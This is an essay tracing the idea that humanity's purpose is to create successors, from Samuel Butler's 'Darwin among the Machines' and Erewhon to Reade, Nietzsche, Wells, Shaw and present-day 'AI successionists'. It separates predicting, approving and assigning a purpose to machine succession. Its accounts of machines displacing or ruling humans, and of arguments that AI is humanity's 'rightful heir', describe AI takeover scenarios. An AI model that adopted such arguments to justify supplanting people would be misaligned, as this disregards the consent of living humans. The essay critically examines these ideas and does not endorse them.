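# The Idea That Humanity's Purpose Is to Create Its Successors: From Samuel Butler to the Singularity Writers

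## What does it mean to say that humanity exists to create its successors?

Some writers hold that human beings will make, or turn into, a kind of being more intelligent than themselves, and that bringing such beings into the world is what humanity is for. The being they have in mind is a successor intelligence: humans make or design it, and it takes over their place as the leading intelligence. In most versions it is a machine, in others a human so changed that the word "human" no longer fits. The chief names and dates are these:

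- 1863: Samuel Butler, English author
- 1929: J. D. Bernal, crystallographer
- 1968: Arthur C. Clarke, science-fiction writer
- 1988: Hans Moravec, roboticist
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, mathematician and science-fiction writer
- 2020s: Daniel Faggella, AI commentator, and other "AI successionists"

These people did not share a doctrine. Butler wrote in a newspaper letter that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors". *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of early writing on self-reproducing machines, found that later authors made much the same forecast but drew opposite morals from it. The most common theme was fear that machines would displace humankind, though a few authors saw machines as a way for humanity's reach to continue after humans went extinct. Calls to let AI succeed humanity have gained momentum in recent years, according to *Reframing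 AI Loss of Control* (2026).

### Three claims

People who discuss succession often make three claims at once, which is why they can draw such different morals from the same forecast. The prediction of succession is the claim that successors will come, with no judgement on whether that is good. Approval of succession is the claim that their coming would be good, or at least acceptable. The purpose claim is that humanity exists to produce successors, as its destiny or its task.

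Plenty of people predict succession without approving of it. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and who expected a superintelligence to rule over humanity. The builder called this "not my preferred outcome", though still better than everyone dying. (A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) explains in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, wisdom and social skill included.)

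Conversely, someone can consistently think that a world run by wiser beings would be an improvement and still expect engineers to fail at making them, or governments to forbid the attempt. People can also approve of some forms of succession and not others. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complains in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that defenders of succession often move from the modest claim that some form of it may one day be desirable to the bold claim that whatever form arrives if nobody prevents it will be good.

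A purpose can go unfulfilled. Someone who thinks an acorn's purpose is to become an oak can accept that most acorns never do. Likewise, someone can believe that humanity exists to create its successors and still expect it to destroy itself first. A purpose also need not be good. Someone might believe that a creator made humans solely to produce machines, and think the plan monstrous. But if "purpose" means a task that people ought to carry out, believing in it implies some approval, since it would be odd to urge people towards a task while thinking its completion unacceptable. Conversely, someone can expect successors and welcome them while believing that humanity never had a purpose.

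Two remarks by technology executives show how a small change in wording can shift a statement from one of these claims to another. Both compare humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer, hands control to the operating system and then has nothing left to do. In a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could find a way to merge with the machines. Being a bootloader is the less attractive of these two possible outcomes. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A success condition is a standard for judging whether something has done its job, so Musk's wording suggests a purpose. *Would the Singularity Foment War?*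 (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took him to be saying that digital beings should replace humans. The one-line post does not strictly say so, since a person can think humanity has a job to do without wanting it to disappear afterwards.

### One sentence taken apart

Consider an invented sentence: "Machines will inherit the Earth, and that is what we were for." All three claims are in it.

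The prediction is that machines will eventually possess the Earth. Supporting it would require evidence that engineers can build machines more capable than people in every area, that such machines could repair and reproduce themselves without human help, and that people will have strong motives to keep building them and no effective means of stopping. This is an empirical claim, however uncertain, and later events could show it to be false.

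The verb "inherit" implies approval, because an heir has a right to the estate. Replacing it with "seize" would remove the approval without changing the forecast. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), used the same metaphor to define AI successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" (quoted in Torres, *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). A speaker needs a moral argument to justify calling AI an heir. Measuring computing power could not answer the questions that, according to Kulveit, such arguments tend to skip: what would make the AIs morally valuable, who has the right to decide, and whether the change should go ahead if living people refuse it.

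The purpose claim, "That is what we were for", is teleological, meaning that it explains a thing or process by an end towards which it moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces two forms of teleology to Plato and Aristotle. Plato described a divine craftsman who shaped the world with a good in view. Aristotle placed the end within the living thing itself, as a principle of its own development. A speaker who follows Plato needs evidence of a maker and of what the maker intended. Before Charles Darwin, many naturalists thought the fine fit between living things and their surroundings was evidence at least of a maker. Natural selection explains that fit without one. Organisms vary at random, some variations happen to help their bearers survive and reproduce, and the helpful variations that offspring inherit become more common.

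Biologists nevertheless go on saying that the heart is for pumping blood, and philosophers have tried to state what this means without a maker. Any such account has to distinguish a real function from accidental usefulness; noses hold up glasses, but that is not what noses are for. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a test with two conditions. The function of X is Z if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and
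(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts pass the test, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from having a heart. Holding up glasses meets condition (b), since it results from having a nose, but it fails (a), since it is not why people have noses. For the invented sentence to pass, the speaker must show that human beings are here because they produce machine successors, which is hard to do when that effect has not happened yet.

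Robert Cummins, another philosopher of the period, offered a standard that is easier to meet. On his account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, as pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people. Someone who says that humanity exists to create its successors would then have to name the larger system, perhaps the growth of intelligence in the universe, and describe humanity's contribution to it. But on this account a part of the body can also have a function in bringing about disease or death, so learning that humanity has such a function would not by itself give anyone a reason to perform it.

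People could also adopt the purpose for themselves, as the founders of a monastery or a space agency do. Evidence about human origins would then hardly matter. The speaker would have to persuade living people that the aim is worth having, which is the moral argument again. Even success there would not justify the past tense in "what we were for", which suggests that humans can disappear once they have created their successors. Parents may believe that they live to raise their children without accepting that they should die once the children are grown.

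### What will happen and what ought to happen

The word "destiny" makes it particularly easy to confuse a prediction with a purpose. An astronomer who says that the Sun's destiny is to swell into a red giant means that this will happen whatever anyone does. A teacher who tells a pupil that her destiny is to play the violin means something like a calling, which the pupil may neglect. "It is our destiny to build our successors" could mean either. A speaker can claim to be making only a forecast when someone questions the ethics, and then use the same words to urge people on.

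Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* begins with the difficulty that "there are two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate". By fate he meant only what will inevitably happen, and he thought desire was a very unreliable guide to it, especially in the near future, where people still care about the persons and events involved. But he thought the two futures were connected, because human desires were already becoming the chief agent of change in the universe, even if the change that came was rarely the one people wanted.

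Forecasts of succession differ from forecasts about the Sun because what people build depends partly on what they want and on what they believe they cannot prevent. The laboratory employee in Teslo's essay was working to produce superintelligence while saying that it could no longer be stopped. Kulveit thinks that stories of inevitability appeal to people in that position because such stories make obsolescence look like destiny instead of defeat. These stories may be true even if they are comforting, but Kulveit deliberately leaves that question aside and writes about why they spread.

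### Replacement and transformation

The idea that humanity exists to create its successors leaves open whether they would replace humans or be transformed humans. In replacement, the successors are separate beings, and humans then die out or lose their leading place. Butler imagined the second outcome, with people living on under the machines much as horses and dogs live under people. In transformation, humans themselves become the successors, for example by merging with machines. Altman's two options in 2017, fading out and merging, were in effect replacement and transformation.

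Writers on the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable or transforms it completely, have often left unclear whether humanity's successors would be machines or enhanced humans. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that the word covers two very different scenarios. In one, artificial intelligence overtakes humanity, which writers often present as a threat to human existence. In the other, people combine their biology with technology and become superintelligent, which writers usually present as a triumph.

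Transhumanists, who believe humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, have mostly hoped for transformation. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom writes that current humanity "need not be the endpoint of evolution" and hopes that people will become posthuman. He uses "posthuman" to mean a being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it is no longer clearly human. Such a being could be a heavily augmented person or a wholly artificial intelligence, so the word does not distinguish transformation from replacement. It also does not imply that no humans are left.

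Posthumanism is a different idea, despite its name. It covers theories in philosophy and the humanities that deny humans a separate or central place in the world. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, insists that we must not replace human primacy with the primacy of machines. A posthumanist of this kind could reject the idea of a successor at the top.

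Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, doubts that the choice between transformation and replacement would matter much to people who stayed biological. Torres expects them to die out either way, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want the resources they consume. This is a forecast about incentives, and transhumanists such as Bostrom say they want a world that respects the choice to remain unenhanced. Still, Torres raises a real complication, since if only some people transform themselves, they may end up replacing everyone else.

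Ordinary children also succeed their parents, but they are the same kind of being, so humanity continues through them. Outside conquerors differ from successors because humans did not make them. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), which Taylor and Dorin summarise, has both conquerors and successors. Invaders from another solar system bring about the end of the human race, but the machines that humans built survive and defeat the invaders. One of the last people calls those machines "the children of men". In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), by contrast, factory-made robots rise against the people who employ them. If creations like these take humanity's place by force, that conquest is still a form of replacement.

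Uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer, makes it harder to distinguish replacement from transformation. Bostrom describes one method in which an implant or a simulation takes over the work of one neuron after another until the person's thinking runs entirely on artificial hardware. Nobody would say that the person had gone after the first neuron, but by the end no biological part of the cortex remains. Technicians might have built an identical system in one step by scanning the brain and discarding it. The same machine could therefore result from a transformation or a replacement, depending on how it was made and on what makes someone the same person over time. Bostrom reports one widely accepted answer, that people survive if their memories, values and dispositions persist and if earlier stages of the person help to cause the later ones. Both methods could meet those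 conditions. A scan that leaves the brain intact causes more trouble, because the original person still exists beside the copy and has an equal or better claim to be the same person.

No individual would need to undergo the full change if it were spread across generations. If each generation accepted a few more implants than its parents had, the species would gradually be transformed through ordinary descent, and nobody could say which children were the first successors.

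## Who first suggested that people were building their own replacements?

Samuel Butler suggested this in June 1863, in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Taylor and Dorin, who searched mainly English-language writing, found nobody earlier who wrote at length about machines that reproduce, evolve and overtake humankind. A few earlier writers had come close. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein stops work on a mate for his creature because he fears that the pair's children might endanger the human species. In *Coningsby* (1844), a novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, the narrator describes the cotton mills of Manchester and asks why anyone should deny that a machine lives, since it breathes, moves and has a voice. He calls the sight of machines making machines the "mystery of mysteries". But he also calls the machine a slave and does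 not consider whether it might become the master.

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave people a way to think about the possibility that they were building their own replacements, because it explained how simple things could turn into complicated ones without anybody planning the result. Within a year Asa Gray, an American botanist and friend of Darwin, was using boats to explain the theory. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter by Taylor and Dorin, suggests that Gray's may be the first published comparison between the evolution of life and that of technology. In his comparison, people fit an old boat with a new rudder or rig, which corresponds to variation. They keep and improve the best sorts for each use and let the others disappear, which corresponds to selection. Boats don't reproduce, so Gray had to imagine that they could. "If boats could engender", he wrote, they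 would pass on their variations as cattle do. Three years later, Butler forecast the future of machines by comparing them to animals.

### The letter to The Press

Butler was a clergyman's son who decided he could not in good conscience be ordained, and he went to New Zealand to farm sheep. He read Darwin there, and in December 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue defending Darwin's theory in The Press, the Christchurch newspaper. A copy reached Darwin, who thought it so clear and accurate that he sent it to an English editor, hoping the editor would reprint it. Darwin's note appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection. Butler therefore already understood natural selection when he made his own use of it the following year.

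Butler signed the new letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, "Cellarius". He began with how quickly machines had developed. Engineers had progressed from the lever, which he treated as the ancestor of all machinery, to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants had hardly changed. He proposed that machines were a new kingdom of nature, which had followed the animals as the animals had followed the plants. He described the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggested that it might one day drive clocks to extinction.

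Engineers were also giving machines what Butler called "self-regulating, self-acting power". In a steam engine's governor, for example, spinning weights fly outwards when the engine runs too fast and cut the supply of steam, so nobody has to stand at the valve. Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect had been for people. In time, he thought, humans would be the inferior race, weaker than the machines and worse at controlling themselves. Machines would be free of jealousy and greed. He listed other griefs they would be spared, some in phrases from Hamlet, such as "the insolence of office". He was joking when he counted this absence of feeling as moral perfection, since even a stone would meet that standard.

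People would then be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and Butler thought they would probably be better off. Machines would need humans to feed them, mend them and help at the birth of their young. If humanity died out, they would suffer as badly as the British would if every animal in Great Britain died and all foreign trade stopped. They would therefore treat people kindly, as people treat their sheep. He added that meat-eating has made the lower animals much happier on balance, a claim that gives readers reason to doubt the comparison. By his own account, the protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help. He thought people were eager to bring that about, since nothing would please them more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Machines would then have little reason to keep people.

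After describing this comfortable captivity, Butler ended by calling for "war to the death" against the machines. He wanted people to destroy every machine at once and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he took the objection as proof that "the mischief is already done" and that people were already slaves. This argument confuses depending on a thing with serving it. Giving up wheat would cause mass starvation, but that does not make people slaves to wheat.

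### The same machines as human limbs

Two years later, back in England, Butler sent The Press a reply to his own earlier letter, titled "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "a drunken night's study". He wrote that a "previous correspondent of this paper" had been wrong to treat machines as separate creatures that would triumph over mankind. He now argued that machines were extra limbs, and he called a human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal".

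Butler argued that tools had shaped human evolution. In his account, an ape that carried a stick slowly got used to standing upright, and found that the stick also worked as a club and a lever. Hands that could hold more things let the mind examine more things, so mind and body developed together. Later people inherited the tools as well as the bodies. Butler saw these tools as extra body parts. He called an umbrella an organ for wet weather, said a pocket-book held part of its owner's memory, and described a railway train as a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people could own at once. He thought bees had a high civilisation but had barely advanced because they had never grasped the idea of adding limbs to their bodies.

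Butler enjoyed the theory's awkward implication that, if tools are limbs, people who can buy more of them have bigger bodies. He first ranked whole peoples by their implements, in the contemptuous language of his day, and then said that the differences that really mattered were between rich and poor. He called the Rothschilds, the banking family, "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". But he added that the man with a thousand horse-power was more highly organised, not better. Anyone who argues that machines deserve to succeed humans because they are more complex also has to show that greater complexity makes them better.

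"Lucubratio Ebria" presents inventions, which had looked like rivals in 1863, as the means by which humans themselves develop. It is therefore an early picture of humans being transformed rather than replaced. Butler did not ask how far this process could go before the result stopped being human.

### The Book of the Machines

Butler expanded the 1863 letter for a London journal in 1865, and again for *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel that the computing pioneer Alan Turing later cited. In the novel, an English traveller reaches a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery long ago. He translates the treatise that persuaded them to do so, which fills three chapters.

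*The Book of the Machines* opens with consciousness. Somebody ignorant of science who saw the Earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it, and would have been wrong. The treatise then considers a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots towards the window. If such mechanical behaviour already contains some consciousness, the higher machines have the germs of it too. If it contains none, then conscious humans descend from unconscious things, and conscious machines might do the same. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machine consciousness impossible, but it gives no reason to expect machines to become conscious, since a great many things have descended from the same hot ball without doing so.

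The Erewhonian author fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, while machines have made their great strides in the last thousand. He also drops the 1863 idea of saintly machines and doubts that people could ever safely rely on a machine's conscience.

*Erewhon* argues that machines breed collectively, so an engine that never builds another engine can still belong to a population that multiplies. Nearly every machine is made with the help of other machines. Red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, because the bee is part of that system. People could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way, an image that the media theorist Marshall McLuhan echoed in the 1960s. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Butler also pointed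 to ant colonies, where specialised members do the breeding, and compared a complicated machine to "a city or society".

People keep their part of the bargain because they benefit from it. In the treatise's words, machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". They live like parasites on human appetites, and humans spend enormous labour on making them breed better. Even a locomotive driver has less control than he seems to have. *The Machines*, the last of the three chapters, observes that he can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but pleases to do so only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they supply him with food and warmth, much as he supplies the engine with coal and water. A nation cannot simply give up its machines either, because suddenly withdrawing steam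 power would be like doubling the population without any more food, and anarchy would follow. It must choose between great suffering now and being gradually superseded later.

Many Erewhonians prefer the second. They repeat the argument of the 1863 letter, that humans would be well-kept animals, and add that the change is at least ten thousand years away and will come too gradually to hurt anyone's pride. They think most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price, and that it would be foolish to refuse a benefit because somebody else gains more from it. They approve of succession, but on the rather low ground that humans would be comfortable.

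The treatise's writer opposes the machines out of revulsion and gives no argument against them. The thought that his race could be superseded horrifies him as much as the thought of having ancestors who were not human. A reader of Darwin in 1872 would have known that people did have such ancestors, and that most people had come to accept it. The novel also contains a rival writer who defends machines as limbs, in words that Butler lifted from "Lucubratio Ebria". His one worry is that machines will make the weak equal to the strong until the human body becomes merely rudimentary. He loses the debate, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they agree on after several years of arguing over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle. Civil wars then nearly ruin the country.

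### Did Butler mean it?

Some reviewers thought that the chapters made fun of Darwin, and Butler wrote to him to deny it. In that letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the idea that machines would supplant humans an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first worked out "for mere fun". In the novel he wanted to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler compared God's government as described in the Bible with the principles seen in nature, and argued that both had the same author. Samuel Butler kept quiet about this partly because the novel already contained as much heresy as he dared to print. In the *Preface to Second Edition* he told the public nearly the same thing, and complained that no reviewer had guessed which book his "specious misuse of analogy"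 was aimed at.

Butler admired Darwin and did not want to offend him, so he had a motive for telling him this. But the preface agrees with the letter, and he would hardly have published it if he had wanted to be taken for a prophet. Still, people do not usually tell a joke four times in nine years, as he did, unless something in it bothers them. He took at least the limb theory seriously, since by his own later account it led him to the ideas about heredity in *Life and Habit*, the earliest of the four books on evolution that *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) reviews.

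Readers disagree about where Butler's joke ends and his argument begins. According to *darwin among the machines*, a page on the artist Joost Rekveld's website, the historian Lewis Mumford thought that only the call to destroy all machines needed to be taken with a pinch of salt. *Babbage Meets Darwin* treats the speeches in *Erewhon* as Butler's own thinking because they grew out of his earlier articles. That reading is too trusting, because the articles contradict each other and the novel contains both sides. The novelist E. M. Forster, who learned from Butler, described his technique as "muddling up the actual and the impossible until the reader isn't sure". The safest reading is that Butler did not believe machines would come to rule, but had found an argument for it whose flaw he could not easily identify. Turing and others could then take up the argument without treating it as a joke.

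### Who does the selecting?

If the argument has a fault, it is most likely in the comparison with natural selection. Designers supply the variation in machines, drawings and workshop habits provide the inheritance, and customers decide which models stay in production, so every stage depends on human minds. A 1910 editorial in *Century Path*, an American Theosophist newsletter, objected to such analogies on the ground that technology evolves only by conscious human selection.

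In 1863 Butler wrote that usefulness to man had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. Selection by people is still selection, but it tends to produce animals that serve people, such as sheep. If people do the choosing, machines should become better servants, and the forecast that they will replace us ought to fail.

*Erewhon* replies that machines "will war eternally" among themselves, with humans doing the fighting for them. For example, a mill owner who dislikes the new power looms must still install them if his competitors do, or go bankrupt, and his competitors are in the same position. Each owner freely picks the machine that serves him best, but none of them has chosen the outcome, in which nobody can manage without machines and anyone who resists is ruined. People can therefore select each machine without humanity controlling the overall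 result.

This supports Butler's claim that people will come to depend on machines, but not that machines will rule them. A loom that sells because it weaves cheaply does not come to want power over people. Demand for self-regulation might close part of the gap, since buyers will pay for an engine that oils itself and keeps its own speed if it saves an attendant's wages. The market does push machines towards doing without people, at least one task at a time, but Butler never properly addressed whether it would ever push them towards having aims of their own.

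The Erewhonian's point about speed is weaker. Machines changed faster than animals because designers can see what went wrong and borrow parts from any other machine, whereas animals cannot take parts from other species. The pace that alarmed him came from human ingenuity, so extending it over another twenty million years requires assuming either that people will keep inventing at the same rate or that machines will take over the inventing.

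### Alfred Marshall's learning machine

In about 1867, Alfred Marshall, a young Cambridge fellow who later became one of the founders of neoclassical economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a small university discussion club. It described a machine that needed nobody to choose for it. Marshall wanted to find out how much of the mind mechanism alone could explain. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes his design. The machine has sensors, moving parts and a great many wheels. Whenever two wheels turn together, the machine joins them with a light band. Each repetition tightens the band until turning one wheel turns the other, which means the machine has learned to associate them. A second set of wheels, which Marshall called the Cerebrum, lets the machine run through a series of future events internally before it acts.

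Marshall then supposed that the machine "might make others like itself". The theologian William Paley had argued that a watch that makes other watches would be even stronger evidence of a designer, but Marshall drew the opposite lesson. The copies would vary slightly by accident, those that found fuel most easily would run longest, and natural selection would be "in full operation" with no breeder or customer involved. In this way machines might evolve cooperation, sympathy and even moral character. A very powerful one might discover laws that humans had missed, and dig for its own coal in places where nobody had heard of it.

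Marshall supplied what Butler's analogy lacked, and he meant it seriously. But he was writing about minds and did not predict that such machines would displace anybody. The paper could have influenced hardly anyone, because it was not printed until 1994.

### George Eliot's silent planet

Eliot imagined machines displacing people in *Shadows Of The Coming Race*, a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator's friend Trost (German for "comfort") is confident that ours will some day be the best of all possible worlds. The narrator replies by describing a future in which machines supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They take over the work of less skilled people first and that of the most intellectual later. The human body decays from disuse, and the human race fades out like a candle flame in sunlight.

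Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" this from *Erewhon*. She may have, or she may have been alluding to it. But she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines, so she could have arrived at the idea without Butler. When her narrator is asked where such ideas come from, he answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

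Butler's Erewhonian could not bear to be outranked, but Eliot added a different reason to mind, which is that our successors might not be conscious. Her narrator wonders whether consciousness is only an "idle parasite" on the work of the brain, which more efficient beings would do without. Her machines carry on activities as intricate as language and everything it brings about, but they feel nothing. Their planet would have mute speeches and discussions, and "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". If Eliot is right about the machines, it hardly matters how far they surpass us, because nobody would be there to benefit.

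### A forecast without a purpose

Neither Butler nor Eliot thought that humanity existed for the sake of the machines. When Butler asked in 1863 what "the end of this mighty movement" would be, he evidently meant its result rather than its goal, because he went straight on to ask about its direction and its upshot. Engineers in his account improve machines because it suits them, and the loss of their own supremacy is a side effect. The Erewhonians who welcome the machines speak of "destinies more glorious than their own", but they are concerned with their own meals and feel no duty to bring those destinies about.

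Butler's comparison with clover is the closest he comes to saying that people have a purpose. If a function is whatever a part contributes to some larger system, as Robert Cummins proposed, then bees have a function in the reproduction of clover, and people could have one in the reproduction of machines. But a bumblebee visits clover for nectar and has its own colony to feed. The plant's need for pollen gives the bee no reason to visit a flower that has no nectar left.

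## How did evolution come to be seen as giving humanity a task?

Butler imagined successors but gave no one a duty to produce them. That duty was added by other writers, who had absorbed the idea of evolution and wanted it to serve some of the purposes of religion. Darwin's theory gave them little support, because natural selection has no preferred direction and can remove organs as well as add them. Tapeworms, for example, have lost the gut their ancestors had. Yet on the last pages of the *Origin* Darwin wrote that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection", and readers who wanted a direction could find one there.

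To turn the theory of evolution into a task for humanity, a writer had to pick out the branch of the tree of life that leads to humans, describe it as an ascent, suppose that the ascent will continue beyond us, and persuade people that they ought to advance it.

### Suffering for posterity

Winwood Reade did all of this in *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), published the same year as *Erewhon*. His history of the world went through four editions in four years, according to Lyon's *William Winwood Reade's Martyrdom and Morality*, and it strongly influenced the young H. G. Wells. The martyrdom of the title is the suffering of each generation for the benefit of the next. Reade described war, famine, slavery and religion as temporary tools that Nature uses to develop humankind and then discards. He thought the time had come to discard religion, and that people had to give up the hope of personal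 immortality so that their posterity could rise.

The last chapter, *The Religion of Reason and Love*, offers them something larger to belong to. In Reade's view, human beings seen from far enough away are the cells of "One Man", who ripens towards perfection while the cells die. He expected science to transform the human body, invent immortality and carry people to other stars, where they would become "manufacturers of worlds". He addressed the people of that age as "pure and radiant beings who shall succeed us on the earth", and told them that scientists in the laboratories of his own day were already preparing the materials. People therefore help to make the successors he imagined, but these are our own descendants, improved by science, rather than a separate kind of being.

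Reade had trouble explaining why anyone should take part. He denied that the Supreme Power has a mind, which rules out a plan in the ordinary sense, though he went on writing about what Nature uses and what the "Unknown God" has ordained. He also insisted that a god has no right to create people except for their own good. By that standard, a scheme that tortures every generation for the sake of the next would be monstrous if anybody had designed it. His better argument is that we owe our comforts to the labours of people now dead and, since we cannot help them in return, we should show our gratitude by helping those who come after us. This argument needs no cosmic purpose, but it supports only leaving our descendants better off and gives no reason to want a new kind of being. Reade's belief that suffering had served progress also made him more willing to accept further suffering. He defended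 European conquest in Asia, and thought European governments ought perhaps to impose forced labour on the colonial subjects he called barbarous.

Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Moscow librarian, thought it was an outrage that the living benefited from the sacrifices of the dead. His followers published his *Philosophy of the Common Task* after he died in 1903. He objected that progress encourages people to feel superior to their parents while enjoying the results of their parents' work. He believed that nature had been a blind force until it began, in human beings, to understand and govern itself, and he wanted people to use this power to bring all their ancestors back to life. They would have to settle other planets to make room. Fedorov's claim about humanity's purpose was about as strong as any, but it did not involve creating successors, because the future would belong to everyone who had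 ever lived.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, read as a young man in the library where Fedorov worked, and historians now group the two as Russian cosmists. Like Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky wanted humans to leave the Earth, and he expected them to perfect themselves over immense periods. He also believed that advanced beings elsewhere had replaced the primitive life they found on other planets with their own kind, ending it painlessly to spare it suffering. He counted humanity among the future perfect beings.

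### A bridge and not a goal

The most famous image of humanity as a stage on the way to something else comes from Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883). In the prologue, the prophet Zarathustra comes down from the mountains to teach a crowd about the *Übermensch*, or "Superman" in early English translations. He calls man "a rope stretched between the animal and the Superman", and says that what is great in man is that he is "a bridge and not a goal". He tells the crowd that he loves those who sacrifice themselves so that the earth may one day belong to the Superman, but they laugh at him and ask to see the rope-dancer they came to watch.

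Arthur C. Clarke later quoted Nietzsche's line about man as a rope between the animal and the Superman when writing about machines. It is doubtful that Nietzsche meant even a new biological species. Zarathustra does tell the crowd that people were once apes, and that man will look as laughable to the Superman as the ape looks to man. Five years later, in *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche asked what type of man "must be bred". But he began that passage by setting aside the question of "what shall replace mankind in the order of living creatures". He added that the more valuable type had already appeared often, as a "happy accident", which cannot be true of a species that does not exist yet. The German verb translated as "bred", *züchten*, can also mean "cultivate".

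The same passage in *The Antichrist* includes the remark that "man is an end", which seems to contradict Zarathustra's description of man as a bridge. But the German words differ. Zarathustra denies that man is a *Zweck*, an aim, while *The Antichrist* calls man an *Ende*, a point where something stops. Nietzsche could therefore hold both that the series of species finishes with us and that humans are not worth much as they are.

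In his autobiography, *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche mocked the "scholarly oxen" who suspected him of Darwinism because of the word *Übermensch* (Superman). Walter Kaufmann, whose 1950 study strongly influenced how English-speaking readers understood Nietzsche, took the Superman to be a person who has mastered and remade himself. Later scholars, including Gregory Moore and John Richardson, think biology mattered more to Nietzsche than Kaufmann allowed. They disagree with Kaufmann about how literally to take Nietzsche's talk of breeding, but in neither reading does anyone manufacture a Superman. Zarathustra, who has already announced that God is dead, tells people that it is time to set themselves a goal. He does not claim that evolution intends the Superman.

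### What comes after man?

In *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London on 24 January 1902, H. G. Wells contrasted two kinds of mind. One looks to the past to explain the present, while the other, which he called creative, "says we are here because things have yet to be". Taken literally, this would make the future a cause of the present, which is what Larry Wright's test requires of anyone who says that humans exist to produce successors. But Wells was describing a habit of thought and offered no evidence that the future does cause the present.

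Wells argued that investigators might work out the general shape of the future from causes already operating, just as geologists had worked out a past nobody had seen from odd-shaped stones that had always been lying about. Individuals are unpredictable, he thought, but they average out in large numbers. Similarly, nobody can predict where one grain of sand will land when a cart tips its load, but anyone can predict the shape of the heap. Wells thought this reasoning showed that "man is not final". The followers of the French philosopher Auguste Comte expected humanity to settle permanently into a well-ordered society, but Wells thought nobody who had grown up since the *Origin* had any excuse for believing this. When he asked what would follow humanity, though, he admitted, "Of course we have no answer".

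He also admitted that his optimism was not based on science. He said that a mass of matter from space might destroy the Earth, a plague might kill everybody, and the Sun would certainly cool. He did not believe these would end humanity, because he had come to believe in "the coherency and purpose in the world". He said the whole lecture rested on a "quite arbitrary belief" that no human being lives in vain.

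Wells did give one reason for hope. In the Carboniferous period, he argued, our ancestors were clammy things hiding from giant amphibians, and life has risen a long way since then, so "why should things cease at man?" This is a fair reason to expect further change, but not necessarily for the better. Wells knew this. In his novel *The Time Machine* (1895), humanity's descendants are a feeble, childlike people and the underground creatures that eat them.

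But in the lecture, the successors are magnificent. They will come from "our race and lineage", understand us better than we understand ourselves, and "reach out their hands amid the stars". Wells expected "a deliberate improvement of the blood and character of the race" to help produce them, which meant that people would partly design their successors by choosing who had children.

### Evolution by willpower

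George Bernard Shaw thought that people could evolve by wanting to. *Back to Methuselah* (Shaw, 1921) consists of five linked plays that run from the Garden of Eden to the year 31,920. The First World War had deepened his doubt that human beings, as they are, can manage a civilisation. He thought statesmen die before they have grown up, so people need to live for three hundred years, and in the plays some of them do.

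Shaw called his theory creative evolution. It held that a Life Force works through living things, and that a creature that wants something badly enough grows the means of getting it. If a weightlifter can put up a muscle, he argued, an equally determined philosopher could "put up a brain". The biology is wrong, because children do not inherit the muscles a parent builds by lifting weights. August Weismann, a German biologist whom Shaw ridiculed, had cut the tails off mice for several generations, and their young were still born with tails.

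The theory gave Shaw a force in nature that wants things, which natural selection could not. Such a force could give humanity a job and also take it away. "If Man will not serve, Nature will try another experiment", he warned in the preface. Nature would then be the one replacing humanity. The successors in the last play, called Ancients, are transformed humans, not something anyone built. They hatch from eggs, tire of love and art within about four years, and then live until an accident kills them. They hope to get rid of their bodies and survive as pure thought.

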